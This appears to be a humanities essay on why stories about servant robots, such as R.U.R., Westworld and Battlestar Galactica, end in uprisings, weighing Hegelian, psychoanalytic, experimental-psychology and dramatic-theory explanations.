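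The bondsman does better than the lord. In the fight he feared for his whole existence, not just for some possession, and that terror unsettled everything he had taken as fixed. In service he learns to hold back his own desires, because he prepares things for someone else to enjoy. Through work he gives an object a lasting shape in which he can see his own mind at work, whereas the lord's pleasures vanish as he has them. Hegel insists that the bondsman needs all three together, because fear without work stays "inward and mute", while work without fear produces only cleverness and a stubbornness that never gets beyond a servant's attitude.

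Hegel then turns to Stoicism, the ancient philosophy that locates freedom in thought, rather than to the revolt a modern reader expects from the bondsman. The next chapter of *The Phenomenology of Mind* describes the Stoic as free "on the throne as well as in fetters", which suits a school whose most famous Roman members were an emperor, Marcus Aurelius, and a former slave, Epictetus. Hegel moves on to scepticism and then to an unhappy mind that contains both lord and bondsman and is in conflict with itself, without ever saying what became of the original lord.

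### How the bondsman became a rebel

*How not to read Hegel* (2019), a post on the philosophy blog Love of All Wisdom, summarizes the popular version of Hegel's master and slave and says every sentence of it is false. In that version, the slaves come to understand their condition better than their masters do, overthrow them and build a more adequate society. The idea is also said to be central to all of Hegel's work and the main inspiration for Karl Marx.

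Arthur (1983), in *Hegel's Master-Slave Dialectic and a Myth of Marxology*, finds that Jean-Paul Sartre popularized the idea that Hegel's master and slave influenced Marx. In 1943 Sartre wrote that this famous relation had greatly influenced Marx, but he didn't explain how he knew. Arthur thinks Sartre was probably echoing Alexandre Kojève, a Russian-born philosopher whose Paris seminar on Hegel in the 1930s drew many of the leading French intellectuals of the next generation. Kojève read Hegel through Marx and Martin Heidegger, and the result, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alexandre Kojève*, is "generally considered a truly original interpretation".

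Kojève, in *Introduction to the Reading of Hegel*, traced the origin of humanity to the fight for recognition. Animals want things like food. People also want others to want things, or to acknowledge their right to them, which is why soldiers will die for a flag that has no biological use. He then treated the master and the slave as the two sides of all history. The master cannot progress because he has staked his life on being master and can imagine nothing better, so others can kill him but not educate him. The slave never wanted to be a slave, so he has every reason to change, and his work gradually remakes the world that keeps him enslaved.

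Kojève's largest addition to Hegel comes at the end, where he argues that the slave needs a revolution to become free. He says that work does not free the slave by itself, but creates the conditions in which the slave can "take up once more the liberating Fight" that he refused at the start. Reform would not be enough, in Kojève's view, because it would leave the slave in his master's world. None of this is in Hegel's chapter. But Kojève's book opens with a translation of that chapter in which only square brackets separate his commentary from Hegel's sentences, so a reader who overlooks the brackets will think the revolution is Hegel's idea.

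The story now has two fights, one that creates slavery and another that ends it. *Counter-violence, a 'Hegelian' myth* (Renault, 2021) follows the second through later writers, including Angela Davis, who lectured on Frederick Douglass at the University of California in 1969. Douglass, aged 16 and enslaved in Maryland, was sent to a farmer named Covey who had a reputation for breaking slaves. One day Douglass took him by the throat, and they fought for nearly two hours. Covey never whipped him again. Davis argues that a master is a master only while the slave sees him as one, and that Covey lost the fight when Douglass stopped doing so. Hegel's bondsman chooses servitude over death, and Paul Gilroy later pointed out that Douglass reverses this, since he decided that any white man who meant to whip him would have to kill him.

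This theory explains revolt better than anything in Hegel, and Douglass's account supports it. But in that account, Douglass wanted his master to stop, and he left him alive.

The same pages of Hegel have also been used to defend slavery. Jaarte shows that Hegel, in later writings and lectures, used the education of the bondsman to defend colonial slavery as temporarily desirable for Africans, whom he considered too primitive to do without it. After the American Civil War, a group of his admirers in St Louis made a similar case for the slavery that had just ended. They had grounds for it in the text, since Hegel says that the bondsman needs fear and discipline to become free. Because the passage can justify both revolt and continued slavery, it is a weak basis for predicting either.

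Hegel's account of the master and slave has lasted partly because it is easy to picture. An essay in the journal Anthropoetics suggests that it is the only moment in Hegel that amounts to a scene, with two flesh-and-blood people facing each other. That would also help explain why critics of plays and films use it so readily.

### Did Hegel have Haiti in mind?

Susan Buck-Morss argued in her 2000 essay "Hegel and Haiti" that Hegel used the Haitian Revolution as the hidden model for his argument about the bondsman, and stopped before the last step because he was afraid of where it led. If she is right, the revolt might belong in the passage after all. The journal *Minerva*, which Hegel read, covered the revolution at length from the autumn of 1804 to the end of 1805, shortly before he finished the *Phenomenology*. The revolution's slogan was liberty or death, and Hegel wrote that people obtain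 freedom "solely by risking life". Deborah Jenson goes further and finds echoes of Dessalines, whose proclamations *Minerva* printed, in Hegel's prose.

The dates are suggestive, and a newspaper reader as keen as Hegel is unlikely to have missed the story, but the text is harder to reconcile with Haiti. As Renault points out, Hegel's fight to the death takes place between equals and makes one of them a bondsman. In Haiti, people who were already slaves fought to become free. To make the passage match, Buck-Morss has to supply a second fight that Hegel left out, so her case depends on how his silence is interpreted. Renault adds that a second fight seems obvious to her only because a century of readers, notably Kojève, had already read it into the passage. Jaarte's evidence also suggests that Hegel was unlikely to admire slave revolts, although it comes from years after 1807 and he may have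 changed his mind.

Andrew Cole raises a further objection based on Hegel's vocabulary. Hegel calls the bondsman a *Knecht*, which in the Germany of his day would have suggested a farmhand or a serf, and he uses a different word, *Sklave*, for plantation slaves. This counts against a link to Haiti, but it brings Hegel closer to *R.U.R.*, because *robota* was the labor that serfs owed.

### Radius and Damon

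Kinyon gives the fullest Hegelian reading of *R.U.R.* and doesn't treat the play as a simple story of the slave's liberation. Radius at first fits Hegel's account. He tells Helena that robots make everything while people only give orders, which is close to Hegel's point that the slave is the one who shapes the world. In the Czech he adds that people "make unnecessary words", a phrase that is as odd in Czech as in English because it applies the verb for making goods to talk. He is also ready to die, and repeatedly tells Helena that she can send him to the stamping mill, where the factory destroys faulty robots.

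In Hegel, however, the fighter who puts little value on his life becomes the lord, and the one who wants to live becomes the bondsman. Kinyon therefore argues that Radius goes backwards. He has worked, so he could advance as the bondsman does, through what he has made. Instead he smashes things, demands to be master of people and restarts the original fight, this time intending to win.

Kinyon thinks Radius could have dominated people and kept them alive, since he is eloquent enough to rouse the robots of the world. But his manifesto orders the robots to exterminate mankind, and his victory leaves nobody to acknowledge him. Hegel described the same mistake, in which the victor kills the only person whose recognition he wanted. The robots end up worse off than Hegel's lord, because they cannot reproduce and need a human being to help them.

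The Czech word for "master", *pán*, supports this reading, since it also means "sir" and "lord". Radius wants to be the *pán* of people, and after the massacre the robots come to Alquist, the last man alive, and call him *pane*, a form of the same word that becomes only "sir" in English. At the end of the full text, Alquist uses the word to address God and recites the verses of Genesis in which God tells mankind to rule over every living thing. Kinyon takes this as a hint that Primus and the robot Helena will start the cycle again with someone else as the slave.

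Damon leads the robots' government and speaks for the group. Kinyon reads him through Immanuel Kant, who held that people should act only on rules they could will everyone to follow. Damon treats the experiments on living robots as a duty that needs no justification, until Alquist chooses him and he asks, "Why me exactly?" Under the knife he stammers that it is better to live. In Kinyon's reading, Damon has now become an individual who can no longer treat himself as just one case under a general rule.

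It is also the closest the play comes to Hegel's bondsman. Damon learns what his life is worth by fearing for his whole existence, whereas Radius never seems to fear anything. Selver's 1923 translation cut Damon, so English-speaking audiences missed this contrast for decades, until Claudia Novack-Jones's 1989 translation restored him.

Kinyon believes that Čapek wrote all this as a criticism of Hegel. Čapek had studied philosophy, and his doctoral dissertation on the American pragmatists is often hostile to German idealism. In a 1924 essay on why he was not a communist, he complained that communism's great slogan was power (*moc*), not help (*pomoc*). Radius, who talks about what robots do and wants to rule, looks like a portrait of the leaders Čapek had in mind. In a note, Kinyon suggests that the target may be the Marxist reading of the master and slave.

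Kinyon's case is good on Čapek's politics but weaker on Hegel. Kinyon quotes nothing by Čapek about the lord and the bondsman, and often relies on Kojève to explain Hegel, although Kojève gave his lectures more than a decade after the play opened. Kinyon answers that such interpretations were already well known in Čapek's time. That is hard to reconcile with Kojève's reputation for originality, or with Renault's observation that in the mid-nineteenth century nobody, including Marx, gave the passage any special importance. The idea that killing is futile is in Hegel's own text, so Čapek could have found it there, but he could also have worked out for himself that a tyrant who kills all his subjects has nobody left to rule.

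### Cylons who cannot risk their lives

McCormick's master's thesis, *Now There's No Difference* (2011), extends the argument to television. McCormick argues that most critics treat robots as stand-ins for human workers, and that it is more interesting to treat them as new selves. McCormick finds one pattern in many stories. People build robots to serve them and justify this by saying that robots are only things. The robots discover their own power through work, fight for recognition and win. They then look down on the surviving humans, as the humans once looked down on them, and the humans begin a struggle of their own.

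The main example is the remade *Battlestar Galactica* (2004–2009). The Cylons, robots that people built to make life easier, rebelled once and left after an armistice. Forty years later they return and destroy the twelve human colonies with nuclear weapons. Some of them now look exactly like people, and when one of these dies, its mind downloads into a new body. McCormick sees a difficulty here in Hegel's terms. The Cylons cannot prove anything by risking their lives, because they have no lives to lose, so the humans can go on regarding them as machines. One officer says "They were built, not born" when the fleet has a chance to wipe them out with a virus.

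A group of rebel Cylons finds a way out of the struggle by giving up immortality. Their leader, Natalie, tells the human government that their lives can be meaningful only if they can die permanently, and she offers to help destroy the hub that makes resurrection possible. The two sides become allies, and in the final episode they settle on Earth 150,000 years ago. Hera, the daughter of a human father and a Cylon mother, becomes an ancestor of everyone now living. McCormick takes this as an escape from Hegel's struggle, since viewers learn that they are part Cylon themselves. The thesis also discusses *Dollhouse*, in which the company that wipes and rents out human minds is named Rossum.

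The reading of Natalie's offer is persuasive, and no other explanation of the uprising plot accounts for the offer so well. The reading of the attack is less persuasive. McCormick says some humans have to survive a robot rebellion so that the robots have someone to recognize them, but the Cylons don't spare anyone for that purpose. The *Galactica* escapes because its equipment is too old for them to disable. Radius does spare Alquist, but because he is useful with his hands. In both stories the machines had been trying to kill everybody, and the survivors are there because the plot needs them.

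### Why kill the masters?

Hegel is most useful for explaining what happens to the people in these stories before the revolt. In the prologue to *R.U.R.*, Domin promises a world in which people do only what they enjoy and live to perfect themselves. Ten years later, people have stopped having children, which Alquist says is because they no longer need anything. They have become Hegel's lords, who consume what others make and leave nothing lasting behind. The reversal of roles follows the same logic, including when the last man takes orders from robots. LaGrandeur noticed a similar exchange of control in Renaissance tales of magicians and their servants, so the idea of masters who come to depend too much on their servants is older than Hegel. Hegel explains why comfort would make such masters less free as well as less competent.

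Hegel's argument does not explain the killing, because it holds that killing gains the victor nothing. Even Kojève, who wanted a revolution, agreed that it does the fighter "no good to kill his adversary". A servant machine that wanted recognition should keep its former masters alive and make them admit that it is free. Kinyon answers that Radius makes a mistake, which is a reasonable explanation for one robot in one play but an odd defence of a theory meant to explain why so many machines do the same thing.

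The stories that follow Hegel most closely tend to end without a massacre. In Isaac Asimov's "The Bicentennial Man" (1976), a household robot named Andrew has a talent for carving wood. He earns money from it, asks for his freedom and wins it in court. Much later he campaigns to be legally declared a man, and succeeds only after arranging for his own brain to fail, so that he will die as people do. He finds himself through work, like Hegel's slave, and stakes his life on recognition, like the master, but he never hurts anyone. Natalie's Cylons also accept death in return for recognition. If the wish for recognition drives these machines, it leads them to courts and negotiation at least as readily as to war.

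Frantz Fanon, the psychiatrist from Martinique who wrote *Black Skin, White Masks* (1952), raised a more basic difficulty. Hegel's lord fights because he wants another self to acknowledge him. In a footnote, Fanon says that the white master in the colonies laughs at the slave's consciousness, and that "what he wants from the slave is not recognition but work." If so, the master's victory gives him what he wanted, and Hegel's reason for thinking the relationship unstable no longer applies.

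Fanon's master is a fair description of Domin, who wants cheap labour, would cut his typist open to settle an argument, and doesn't care what she thinks of him. The description fits some real slaveholders less well, since those who believed in the Sambo stereotype clearly wanted to be loved. Fiction has masters of that kind too, such as Victor Frankenstein, who had no work for his new species but hoped it would bless him.

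Fanon also thought that Hegel's bondsman turns away from the lord and towards the thing he is making, while the colonial slave turns towards the master and wants to be like him. Damon says much the same in *R.U.R.* when he tells Alquist that robots have to kill and rule if they want to be like people. Fanon's reason, as Renault explains, was that Black people in the French colonies had received their freedom from white people without a fight, and recognition given this way left them unsure of its worth. Since equality from Helena would still be a gift from the owner's wife, this helps explain one of the play's stranger moments, when she promises Radius that nobody will command him and he is not at all grateful.

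All of this assumes a machine that cares how people see it. Kojève held that a stone or a plant desires nothing, an animal desires only things, and none of them can become a self. By that standard Sulla, who wants nothing and does not mind dying, ranks below an animal. McCormick argues that robots can acquire selves through forced labour, as the bondsman does. But the bondsman had a self before he started work. He had already fought for recognition and lost, and the terror of that defeat makes his labour educational. The ordinary robots never suffered such a defeat, because the factory made them as servants, and they have no fear of death to learn from. On Hegel's account, work could give them skill but not selves, however long they did it.

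The philosopher Richard Winfield concludes from Hegel that no machine will ever be conscious or have desires. McCormick replies that Hegel thought of the self as constantly changing, and that technology changes too. Both may be claiming too much. Even if a machine could come to have desires, it need not desire recognition, and Hegel gives no reason why an engineer who wanted work done would give it that desire. In *R.U.R.*, the robots acquire this desire through changes that Gall makes to please Helena.

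## Psychoanalytic readings: the uncanny and the return of the repressed

Hegel's account works only if the machine wants something from people. Psychoanalytic critics don't need this assumption, because they look for the hostility in the people who build the machine or pay to watch it. Sigmund Freud held that people push unacceptable wishes and memories out of awareness, which he called repression, and that these return in disguise as dreams, symptoms or slips of the tongue. Critics who apply this "return of the repressed" to the uprising plot treat the rebel machine as the disguise. Much of their vocabulary comes from Freud's 1919 essay on the uncanny, the unease people feel at something both familiar and strange. He was answering an earlier essay that discussed waxworks and automata at length, and neither essay is about servants.

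### Jentsch, Freud and a clockwork doll

In *On the Psychology of the Uncanny*, the German psychiatrist Ernst Jentsch (1906) asked when people feel the uncanny rather than defining it. He concluded that they feel it when they are unsure of something, above all when they half-consciously doubt whether a thing is alive. In one example, a traveller in a forest sits down on a tree trunk, and it moves. He feels a peculiar terror until he recognizes a giant snake, and then he is merely afraid of getting hurt. Wax figures in dim light have a similar effect, and some visitors stay uneasy even after they have worked out which figures are wax. Small clockwork toys bother hardly anyone, but life-size machines that dance or blow trumpets are unsettling, especially when they are well made.

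Jentsch also noticed that storytellers exploit this by leaving readers unsure whether a character is a person or an automaton, and by keeping the doubt in the background so that they don't stop to settle it. He said E. T. A. Hoffmann had often done this successfully, but he didn't name a story. Freud took him to mean mainly "The Sandman" (1816), and used the story to argue against him.

In "The Sandman", a nurse tells the boy Nathanael that the Sandman steals the eyes of children who won't go to bed. Nathanael decides that the Sandman is Coppelius, a lawyer who visits his father at night and once threatens to burn out the boy's eyes. An explosion later kills the father, and Coppelius disappears. As a student, Nathanael buys a spyglass from an optician named Coppola. He looks through it at Olimpia, a professor's daughter, and falls in love with her. She dances in perfect time and says little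 except "Ach!" Nathanael goes mad when he finds the professor and Coppola fighting over her and discovers that she is clockwork. He seems to recover, but then tries to throw his fiancée off a tower, sees Coppelius in the crowd below, and jumps.

In *The Uncanny*, Freud (1919) thought that doubt about whether Olimpia was alive had little to do with the tale's power, and that Hoffmann treated her with a touch of satire. He pointed out that readers know by the end that Coppola really is Coppelius, yet the story is no less uncanny. He traced the effect to the fear of losing one's eyes, which he considered a substitute for the fear of castration, with the Sandman as the dreaded father. In a long footnote, he interpreted Olimpia as a split-off part of Nathanael that personifies his "feminine attitude towards his father in his infancy".

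Freud's case against Jentsch is weaker than it looks. Readers may stop doubting who Coppola is, but Jentsch meant doubt about whether a figure is alive. Hoffmann's characters react as Jentsch's account would predict. In a line that Freud Museum London quotes, a friend tells Nathanael, "We find your Olympia quite uncanny". After Olympia is exposed as an automaton, the young men of the town ask their sweethearts to sing a little out of time to make sure they are human.

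Neither man's theory links Olimpia to an uprising, because she has no job and harms nobody. The professor passes her off as his daughter, and Nathanael and the two makers commit all the violence.

Freud's general theory of the uncanny is more useful here. He found in dictionaries that *heimlich* can mean both "homely" and "secret", and that in the second sense it can mean nearly the same as its apparent opposite, *unheimlich* ("uncanny"). He concluded that the uncanny is something long familiar that repression has made strange. One of the dictionary examples he copied out describes a lamb so *heimlich* that it eats out of the speaker's hand. Another describes somebody who is *heimlich*, deceitful and malicious "towards cruel masters". The same word can thus describe a tame animal and a secretly resentful servant. Freud didn't comment on these two examples, although they are closer to the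 uprising plot than anything in "The Sandman".

Freud came closer to explaining why masters expect a revolt in a passage on the evil eye. People who own something valuable and fragile, he wrote, fear the envy of others because they imagine the envy they would feel in their place. A slaveholder might likewise suspect a cheerful servant because he knows how he would feel about doing the work. This explanation even covers a machine that feels nothing, because the owner imagines the resentment. It hardly needs repression, though, since a guilty conscience and a little imagination would be enough to make an owner expect revolt.

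Freud also saw that living objects in fiction often aren't uncanny. Furniture and tin soldiers come to life in Hans Christian Andersen's stories without disturbing readers, because fairy tales allow such things from the start. A living doll is disturbing only if the writer has pretended to describe the ordinary world. By that standard, most robots in science fiction should not be uncanny either, since readers accept them from the first page. In *R.U.R.*, Čapek even uses Jentsch's kind of doubt for comedy. Helena mistakes the robot Sulla for a woman, then mistakes the human managers for robots and offers to help them.

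### Robin Wood's formula and *Westworld*

The film critic Robin Wood turned Freud's idea of the return of the repressed into a theory of monsters. In "An Introduction to the American Horror Film" (1979), he reduced the genre to a formula in which a monster threatens normality. He used "normality" to mean what a society's dominant groups take for granted, such as marriage, the family and the police. The monster embodies what people have had to repress to live that way.

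Wood followed the philosopher Herbert Marcuse in separating the repression that any social life requires, such as learning to wait, from the surplus that a particular society demands, such as growing up to be a monogamous employee. People project this surplus onto others and hate it in them, and Wood's list of these others includes women, workers and foreign cultures. He described the true subject of horror as "the struggle for recognition of all that our civilization represses or oppresses", which brings him close to the Hegelian critics. He also thought audiences enjoy watching the monster smash the rules they live by. Servant machines fit his formula easily, since people in fiction usually build them to replace workers or women.

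Michael Crichton's film *Westworld* (1973) is a good test case for the psychoanalytic reading. Guests pay a thousand dollars a day to visit a resort where they can shoot or sleep with robots that play cowboys, medieval courtiers and Romans. At night, crews collect the damaged robots, and technicians repair them underground for the next day. Peter, a nervous newcomer, shoots a robot called the Gunslinger in a saloon and enjoys it more than he expected. The Gunslinger comes back, and Peter shoots him again. Then the machines begin to fail. A robot snake bites Peter's friend John, and a robot serving girl refuses a guest. At their third meeting, the Gunslinger kills John with a real bullet and hunts Peter through the resort.

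In Wood's terms, normality is the well-off guest on holiday, and the resort lets him act out the violence and lust he represses at home. The robots bear the consequences out of his sight. Peter has killed the Gunslinger twice, and the Gunslinger keeps returning with the same blank face. The Gunslinger is also Peter's double, because he now does to guests what guests have been doing to robots. Wood considered doubling the typical relation between a monster and normality. This reading explains why the chase feels like a punishment even though nobody in the film calls it one.

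Other parts of the film fit less well. The resort's staff compare the breakdowns to an infectious disease passing from machine to machine, and no robot mentions a grievance. Near the end, a guest for once treats a servant machine as a person in distress, but the film presents this as a mistake. Peter finds a young woman chained in a dungeon, takes pity on her and gives her water, which short-circuits her because she is a robot.

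### Whose repression?

Psychoanalytic readings of robots often merge the claim that the machine represses its anger with the claim that the masters repress their knowledge that the servant is a person. A story can support either claim without the other.

A machine that represses its anger does not know that it is angry, unlike Melville's Babo, who knows what he feels and hides it from the master, as people with a hidden transcript do. The best example of repression is the robot cramp in *R.U.R.*, an unexplained fit of smashing things that closely resembles a Freudian symptom. In Isaac Asimov's story "Little Lost Robot" (1947), the robot psychologist Susan Calvin states the theory outright when she says that all normal life, "consciously or otherwise, resents domination", and that only the law against harming people keeps robots slavish.

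The television remake of *Westworld* (2016–2022) builds its plot on this claim. Technicians erase the robots' memories of what guests do to them, but fragments come back. The robots Dolores and Maeve gradually work out their histories and turn on the people who run the park. Even here "repression" is a loose word, because in Freud's theory a mind hides things from itself, whereas engineers wiped Dolores's memory. The claim does not fit Radius at all, since he tells Helena what he wants as soon as she asks.

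The claim about the masters explains different scenes, such as the managers' dismissal of the cramp in *R.U.R.* and Captain Delano's day among the rebels. If these people are trying hard not to know something, it makes sense that they miss every warning and the revolt astonishes them. But there are more ordinary reasons to ignore a warning, such as the orders that Busman, the commercial director, has to fill. Freud also used the term disavowal, for refusing to accept a fact that one has clearly perceived. Disavowal fits these managers better than repression, because Dr. Gall admits what pain will do to the robots and keeps working on it.

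The masters' repression cannot explain why the machines attack. A manager's refusal to see that Sulla is a person does not give her a reason to kill him. The machine's own repression would provide a reason, but only if somebody had built a mind complex enough to hide things from itself, and Rossum's firm was trying to save money by building simpler minds.

Carl Jung's "shadow" is a related idea. It is the side of the personality that a person refuses to acknowledge and tends to notice in other people instead. When a reporter brought up the idea with Microsoft's Bing chatbot in February 2023, the chatbot described a "shadow self". Andersen's tale "The Shadow" (1847) closely resembles the uprising plot. A scholar's shadow leaves him, grows rich and returns dressed as a gentleman. It persuades the scholar to travel as its shadow, and when he threatens to reveal the truth, it has him put to death.

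The novelist Ursula K. Le Guin read the tale through Jung in her essay "The Child and the Shadow" (1975). For Jung, the remedy is to recognize the shadow, with its good and bad qualities, as one's own. His theory therefore fits a story in which master and machine come to terms better than Wood's does. It fits less well when a machine has interests of its own, as the robots of Le Havre do when they form a union, because it treats the shadow as part of the person who casts it.

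### Could any story count against the theory?

The philosopher Karl Popper complained that psychoanalysis could explain whatever people did. He imagined one man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and another who gives his life to save a child. A Freudian could say that the first suffered from repression and that the second had achieved sublimation, the redirection of a forbidden wish into something admirable. Critics have the same freedom with stories about servant machines. They can say that the repressed has returned if the robot attacks, or that the repression is holding if it stays loyal, like Asimov's Robbie. They could even say that Goethe's broom, which cannot stop fetching water, has what Freud called a compulsion to repeat.

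In Fritz Lang's film *Metropolis* (1927), an inventor gives a robot the face of Maria, a saintly young woman whom the city's workers trust, and the robot incites them to wreck the machines that keep the city running. In "The Vamp and the Machine" (1981), the critic Andreas Huyssen argues that the film recasts the fear of technology as men's fear of female sexuality, which he traces to castration anxiety. This is convincing for the scene in which the robot dances almost naked for leering rich men. But the robot follows its maker's plan from beginning to end. Huyssen's reading would work just as well if the robot had rebelled, so it cannot explain why so many stories end in rebellion.

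The philosopher Adolf Grünbaum disagreed with Popper's complaint. He argued that evidence could refute many of Freud's claims, and that the trouble was the poor quality of the evidence for them. The claim about the masters can at least be put in a testable form. If denying that servants are persons leads to uprisings in fiction, stories full of such denial should seldom end with the servants still devoted. *Star Wars* (1977) is a large exception. A barman bans droids from his bar and a farmer orders R2-D2's memory erased, yet R2-D2 and C-3PO remain loyal to their owners for film after film. A determined critic could still defend the claim against this counterexample by saying that the repressed has not returned yet.

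Freud was more cautious about his theory of the uncanny than many of his followers. He admitted that for almost every example that supported it, he could find a similar one that contradicted it. He added that most of the contradictions came from fairy stories, which is a problem for anyone applying the theory to fiction.

### Experiments on machines that seem to feel

Psychologists have tried to explain the unease without referring to childhood. Many start from the Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori, who suggested in 1970 that people like robots more as they look more human, but that this liking drops sharply when the robots look almost human. *Creepy cats and strange high houses* (Diel and MacDorman, 2021) describes this dip, the "uncanny valley", as a region where an entity risks causing a cold, eerie, repellent feeling.

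The phrase "uncanny valley" makes Mori sound like a follower of Freud, but the resemblance comes from translation. Mori wrote about *shinwakan*, or affinity, and MacDorman and Entezari (2015) give *bukimi* as the Japanese for eeriness. His curve relates how human a robot looks to how people feel about it, and it involves no repressed wishes. His idea is closer to Jentsch's discussion of trumpet-blowing automata. Researchers still disagree about whether the curve is right, and *Human-Like Robots and the Uncanny Valley*, a meta-analysis of 49 studies with 3,556 participants, calls the findings inconclusive.

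In *Feeling robots and human zombies*, Gray and Wegner (2012) proposed that a human face on a robot is disturbing because it makes people see a mind in the robot. They divided the mind into agency (the capacity to plan and act) and experience (the capacity to feel), and predicted that only experience would make a machine unnerving.

The first experiment had 120 participants, recruited at subway stations and dining halls in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Each watched a twelve-second video of a robot called Kaspar, filmed either with its lifelike face showing or from behind, so that only wires and electrical parts were visible. Viewers rated their unease from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("extremely"). Average unease was low in both groups, but higher for the face (1.77) than for the wiring (1.32). People who saw the face also thought Kaspar more capable of pain and fear (1.71 against 1.30), but no more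 capable of planning. Ratings of its capacity to feel predicted unease, but ratings of its agency did not.

In the next experiment, 45 people read about a supercomputer, the "Delta-Cray", without seeing a face. It was described to some as simply powerful, to others as having self-control and the ability to plan, and to others as feeling hunger, fear and other emotions. The powerful computer scored 1.22 for unease and the planning one 1.36, but the one with emotions scored 3.27. Gray and Wegner then tested the reverse, a person who lacks these abilities, with 44 people and a picture of a man. He scored 1.88 when he was described as normal, 1.98 when described as unable to plan, and 2.88 when described as unable to feel.

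Gray and Wegner conclude that people expect humans to feel and machines not to, and that violating either expectation unsettles them. This account is simpler than Freud's and explains the effect of lifelike dolls at least as well. A Freudian could answer that the expectation covers up a childhood belief that everything is alive, but the results can be explained without that addition. The evidence is limited because there were only about fifteen people for each description, and the study used only one robot, one computer and one man.

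Later studies support part of the account. Eight years afterwards, *The Uncanny of Mind in a Machine*, by Appel, Izydorczyk and colleagues, reported four online experiments that used written descriptions of robots. Participants again rated robots that could feel as eerier than robots that could plan, but unlike Gray and Wegner's participants, they also rated planning robots as eerier than robots without a mind. *Aversion against machines with complex mental abilities* (Grundke, Appel and Stein, 2024) tested predictions registered in advance on much larger samples. On a seven-point scale, 391 German speakers gave a robot that could think and feel an average of 3.38 for eeriness, against 1.91 for a robot that was only a tool. Among 617 Americans, the scores were 3.78 and 2.40. Because the robot had both abilities, the result does not show which one bothered people. The gap was wider among people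 who already disliked robots and narrower among those who enjoyed technology.

The evidence linking eeriness to a machine's perceived capacity to feel gets weaker when people have a machine in front of them. In *Robots with Display Screens*, a 2013 study in which 30 people interacted with a real robot, the robot's perceived capacity to feel did not correlate significantly with eeriness. Jang, Lee and Song (2026), in *Uncanny Valley in Conversation*, report a similar challenge from a statistical review of earlier experiments. In that review, a machine's appearance often mattered more than its supposed feelings, and descriptions of those feelings made almost no difference once participants could also see the machine.

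Jang and colleagues also had 193 Korean students chat with a scripted AI counsellor called Cure. When its picture showed a faceless device, students felt closer to Cure if it shared someone else's painful experience than if it kept to facts, but closeness declined when Cure claimed such an experience as its own. When the picture showed a woman, closeness generally rose as Cure's disclosures became more personal. This fits the idea that people resist feelings in an obvious machine, but the study measured closeness and trust, not eeriness.

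Another possibility is that people attribute a mind to the machine at first and then stop doing so. In an experiment described in Emory Magazine's *Uncanny Robots*, people saw pictures of human, mechanical and android faces for different lengths of time. The longer they saw the androids, the less alive the androids seemed. On this account, the uncanny robot would change from a person into a thing, the reverse of what happens to the servant machine in an uprising plot.

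Gray and Wegner's account fits the middle of *R.U.R.* better, where the servants begin to feel. Sulla can type, talk and reason but feels nothing, and she is more funny than eerie. The trouble starts after Gall changes the robots' nerves. But the Gunslinger in the 1973 *Westworld* never shows any feeling. He is frightening because he can track a man across a desert and shoot straight, and both abilities are matters of agency. The planning supercomputer hardly disturbed Gray and Wegner's volunteers, but it posed no such threat to them.

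## Dramatic conflict as the simpler explanation

A film about a resort where all the robots work properly would have very little plot, and Michael Crichton may have needed no better reason to make the robots of *Westworld* go wrong. Stories need trouble, and because a servant is defined by its obedience, the most obvious trouble is that it stops obeying. On this view, a writer could easily invent the uprising plot without ever having thought about slavery, Hegel or the unconscious.

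### Reversal and will

In the *Poetics*, Aristotle thought reversals and recognitions were the most powerful sources of emotional interest in a tragedy. A reversal is "a change by which the action veers round to its opposite". In his example, a messenger comes to free Oedipus from his fears about his mother but does the opposite by revealing who Oedipus is. A recognition, in Aristotle's sense rather than Hegel's, is a character's change from ignorance to knowledge. Aristotle thought it worked best when it coincided with the reversal. Čapek follows this advice closely in *R.U.R.*, when the leaflets on the mail ship turn the managers' relief into terror.

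Aristotle's account covers the earlier steps of the uprising plot as well as the revolt. An action can turn into its opposite only if it starts far from where it ends, so the servant begins by obeying without complaint. Aristotle also insisted that a reversal should follow from earlier events by necessity or probability, and not merely come after them. A robot that killed its owner for no reason would break this rule, so the writer plants a warning, such as the robot cramp, which the audience notices and the managers explain away. Writers may make the servant seem content until the day it attacks simply because this makes a well-constructed plot, and not because of slaveholders' nightmares or repression.

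The French critic Ferdinand Brunetière looked for what all plays have in common and concluded, in *The Law of the Drama* (1894), that audiences want "the spectacle of a will striving towards a goal" by means it has consciously chosen. The obstacle determines the kind of play. The play is a tragedy if the will struggles against something it cannot overcome, such as fate, and a comedy if two opposed wills meet on roughly equal terms. The American critic Brander Matthews, who helped spread the idea, restated it in *Playwrights on Playmaking* (1923) as the audience's desire "to behold a conflict".

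Brunetière illustrated his law with two servants. Gil Blas, the hero of an eighteenth-century novel by Alain-René Lesage, works for a canon, an actress and a nobleman, and takes each post because chance offers it. He has no particular aim, so Brunetière thought nobody could make a play out of him. Figaro, the valet in Beaumarchais's comedy *The Marriage of Figaro*, wants to keep his fiancée away from his master, and invents one scheme after another until the wedding is safe.

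Sulla, the typist in *R.U.R.*, has even less will than Gil Blas. By Brunetière's law, a perfectly obedient robot can be a prop or an obstacle in a play about someone else, but never the hero or the villain. To give it a leading part, a writer has to give it a will, and the audience sees a servant's will most clearly where it departs from the master's. This is the best argument for the simple view because it explains why robots acquire desires and become disobedient at about the same point in the story.

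The critic William Archer objected to Brunetière's law in *Play-Making* (1912), arguing that Oedipus hardly struggles during his play and instead suffers one revelation after another. Archer thought drama needed a crisis, and a robot can provide a crisis at least as easily as it can provide a conflict.

*Trouble with a Capital T*, an article on the psychologist Jerome Bruner, describes his broader theory that stories depend on a mismatch between their elements, which he called Trouble. The critic Kenneth Burke had identified these elements as an act, an agent, an agency (the means the agent uses), a scene and a purpose. Stories about servant machines can easily create such a mismatch. Domin sells robots as an agency, a means to other people's ends, and some of them turn out to be agents. Goethe's broom never becomes an agent, but it also creates Trouble because, as an agency, it goes far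 beyond the apprentice's purpose.

If these stories include a revolt because plots need conflict, writing without a plot should not include one. Aristotle's remarks on the self-weaving shuttle and General Electric's "Slaves" advertisement fit this prediction. But Canning's speech on the West Indies was about policy and had no plot either, and he still expected violence.

### A hundred-times-told tale

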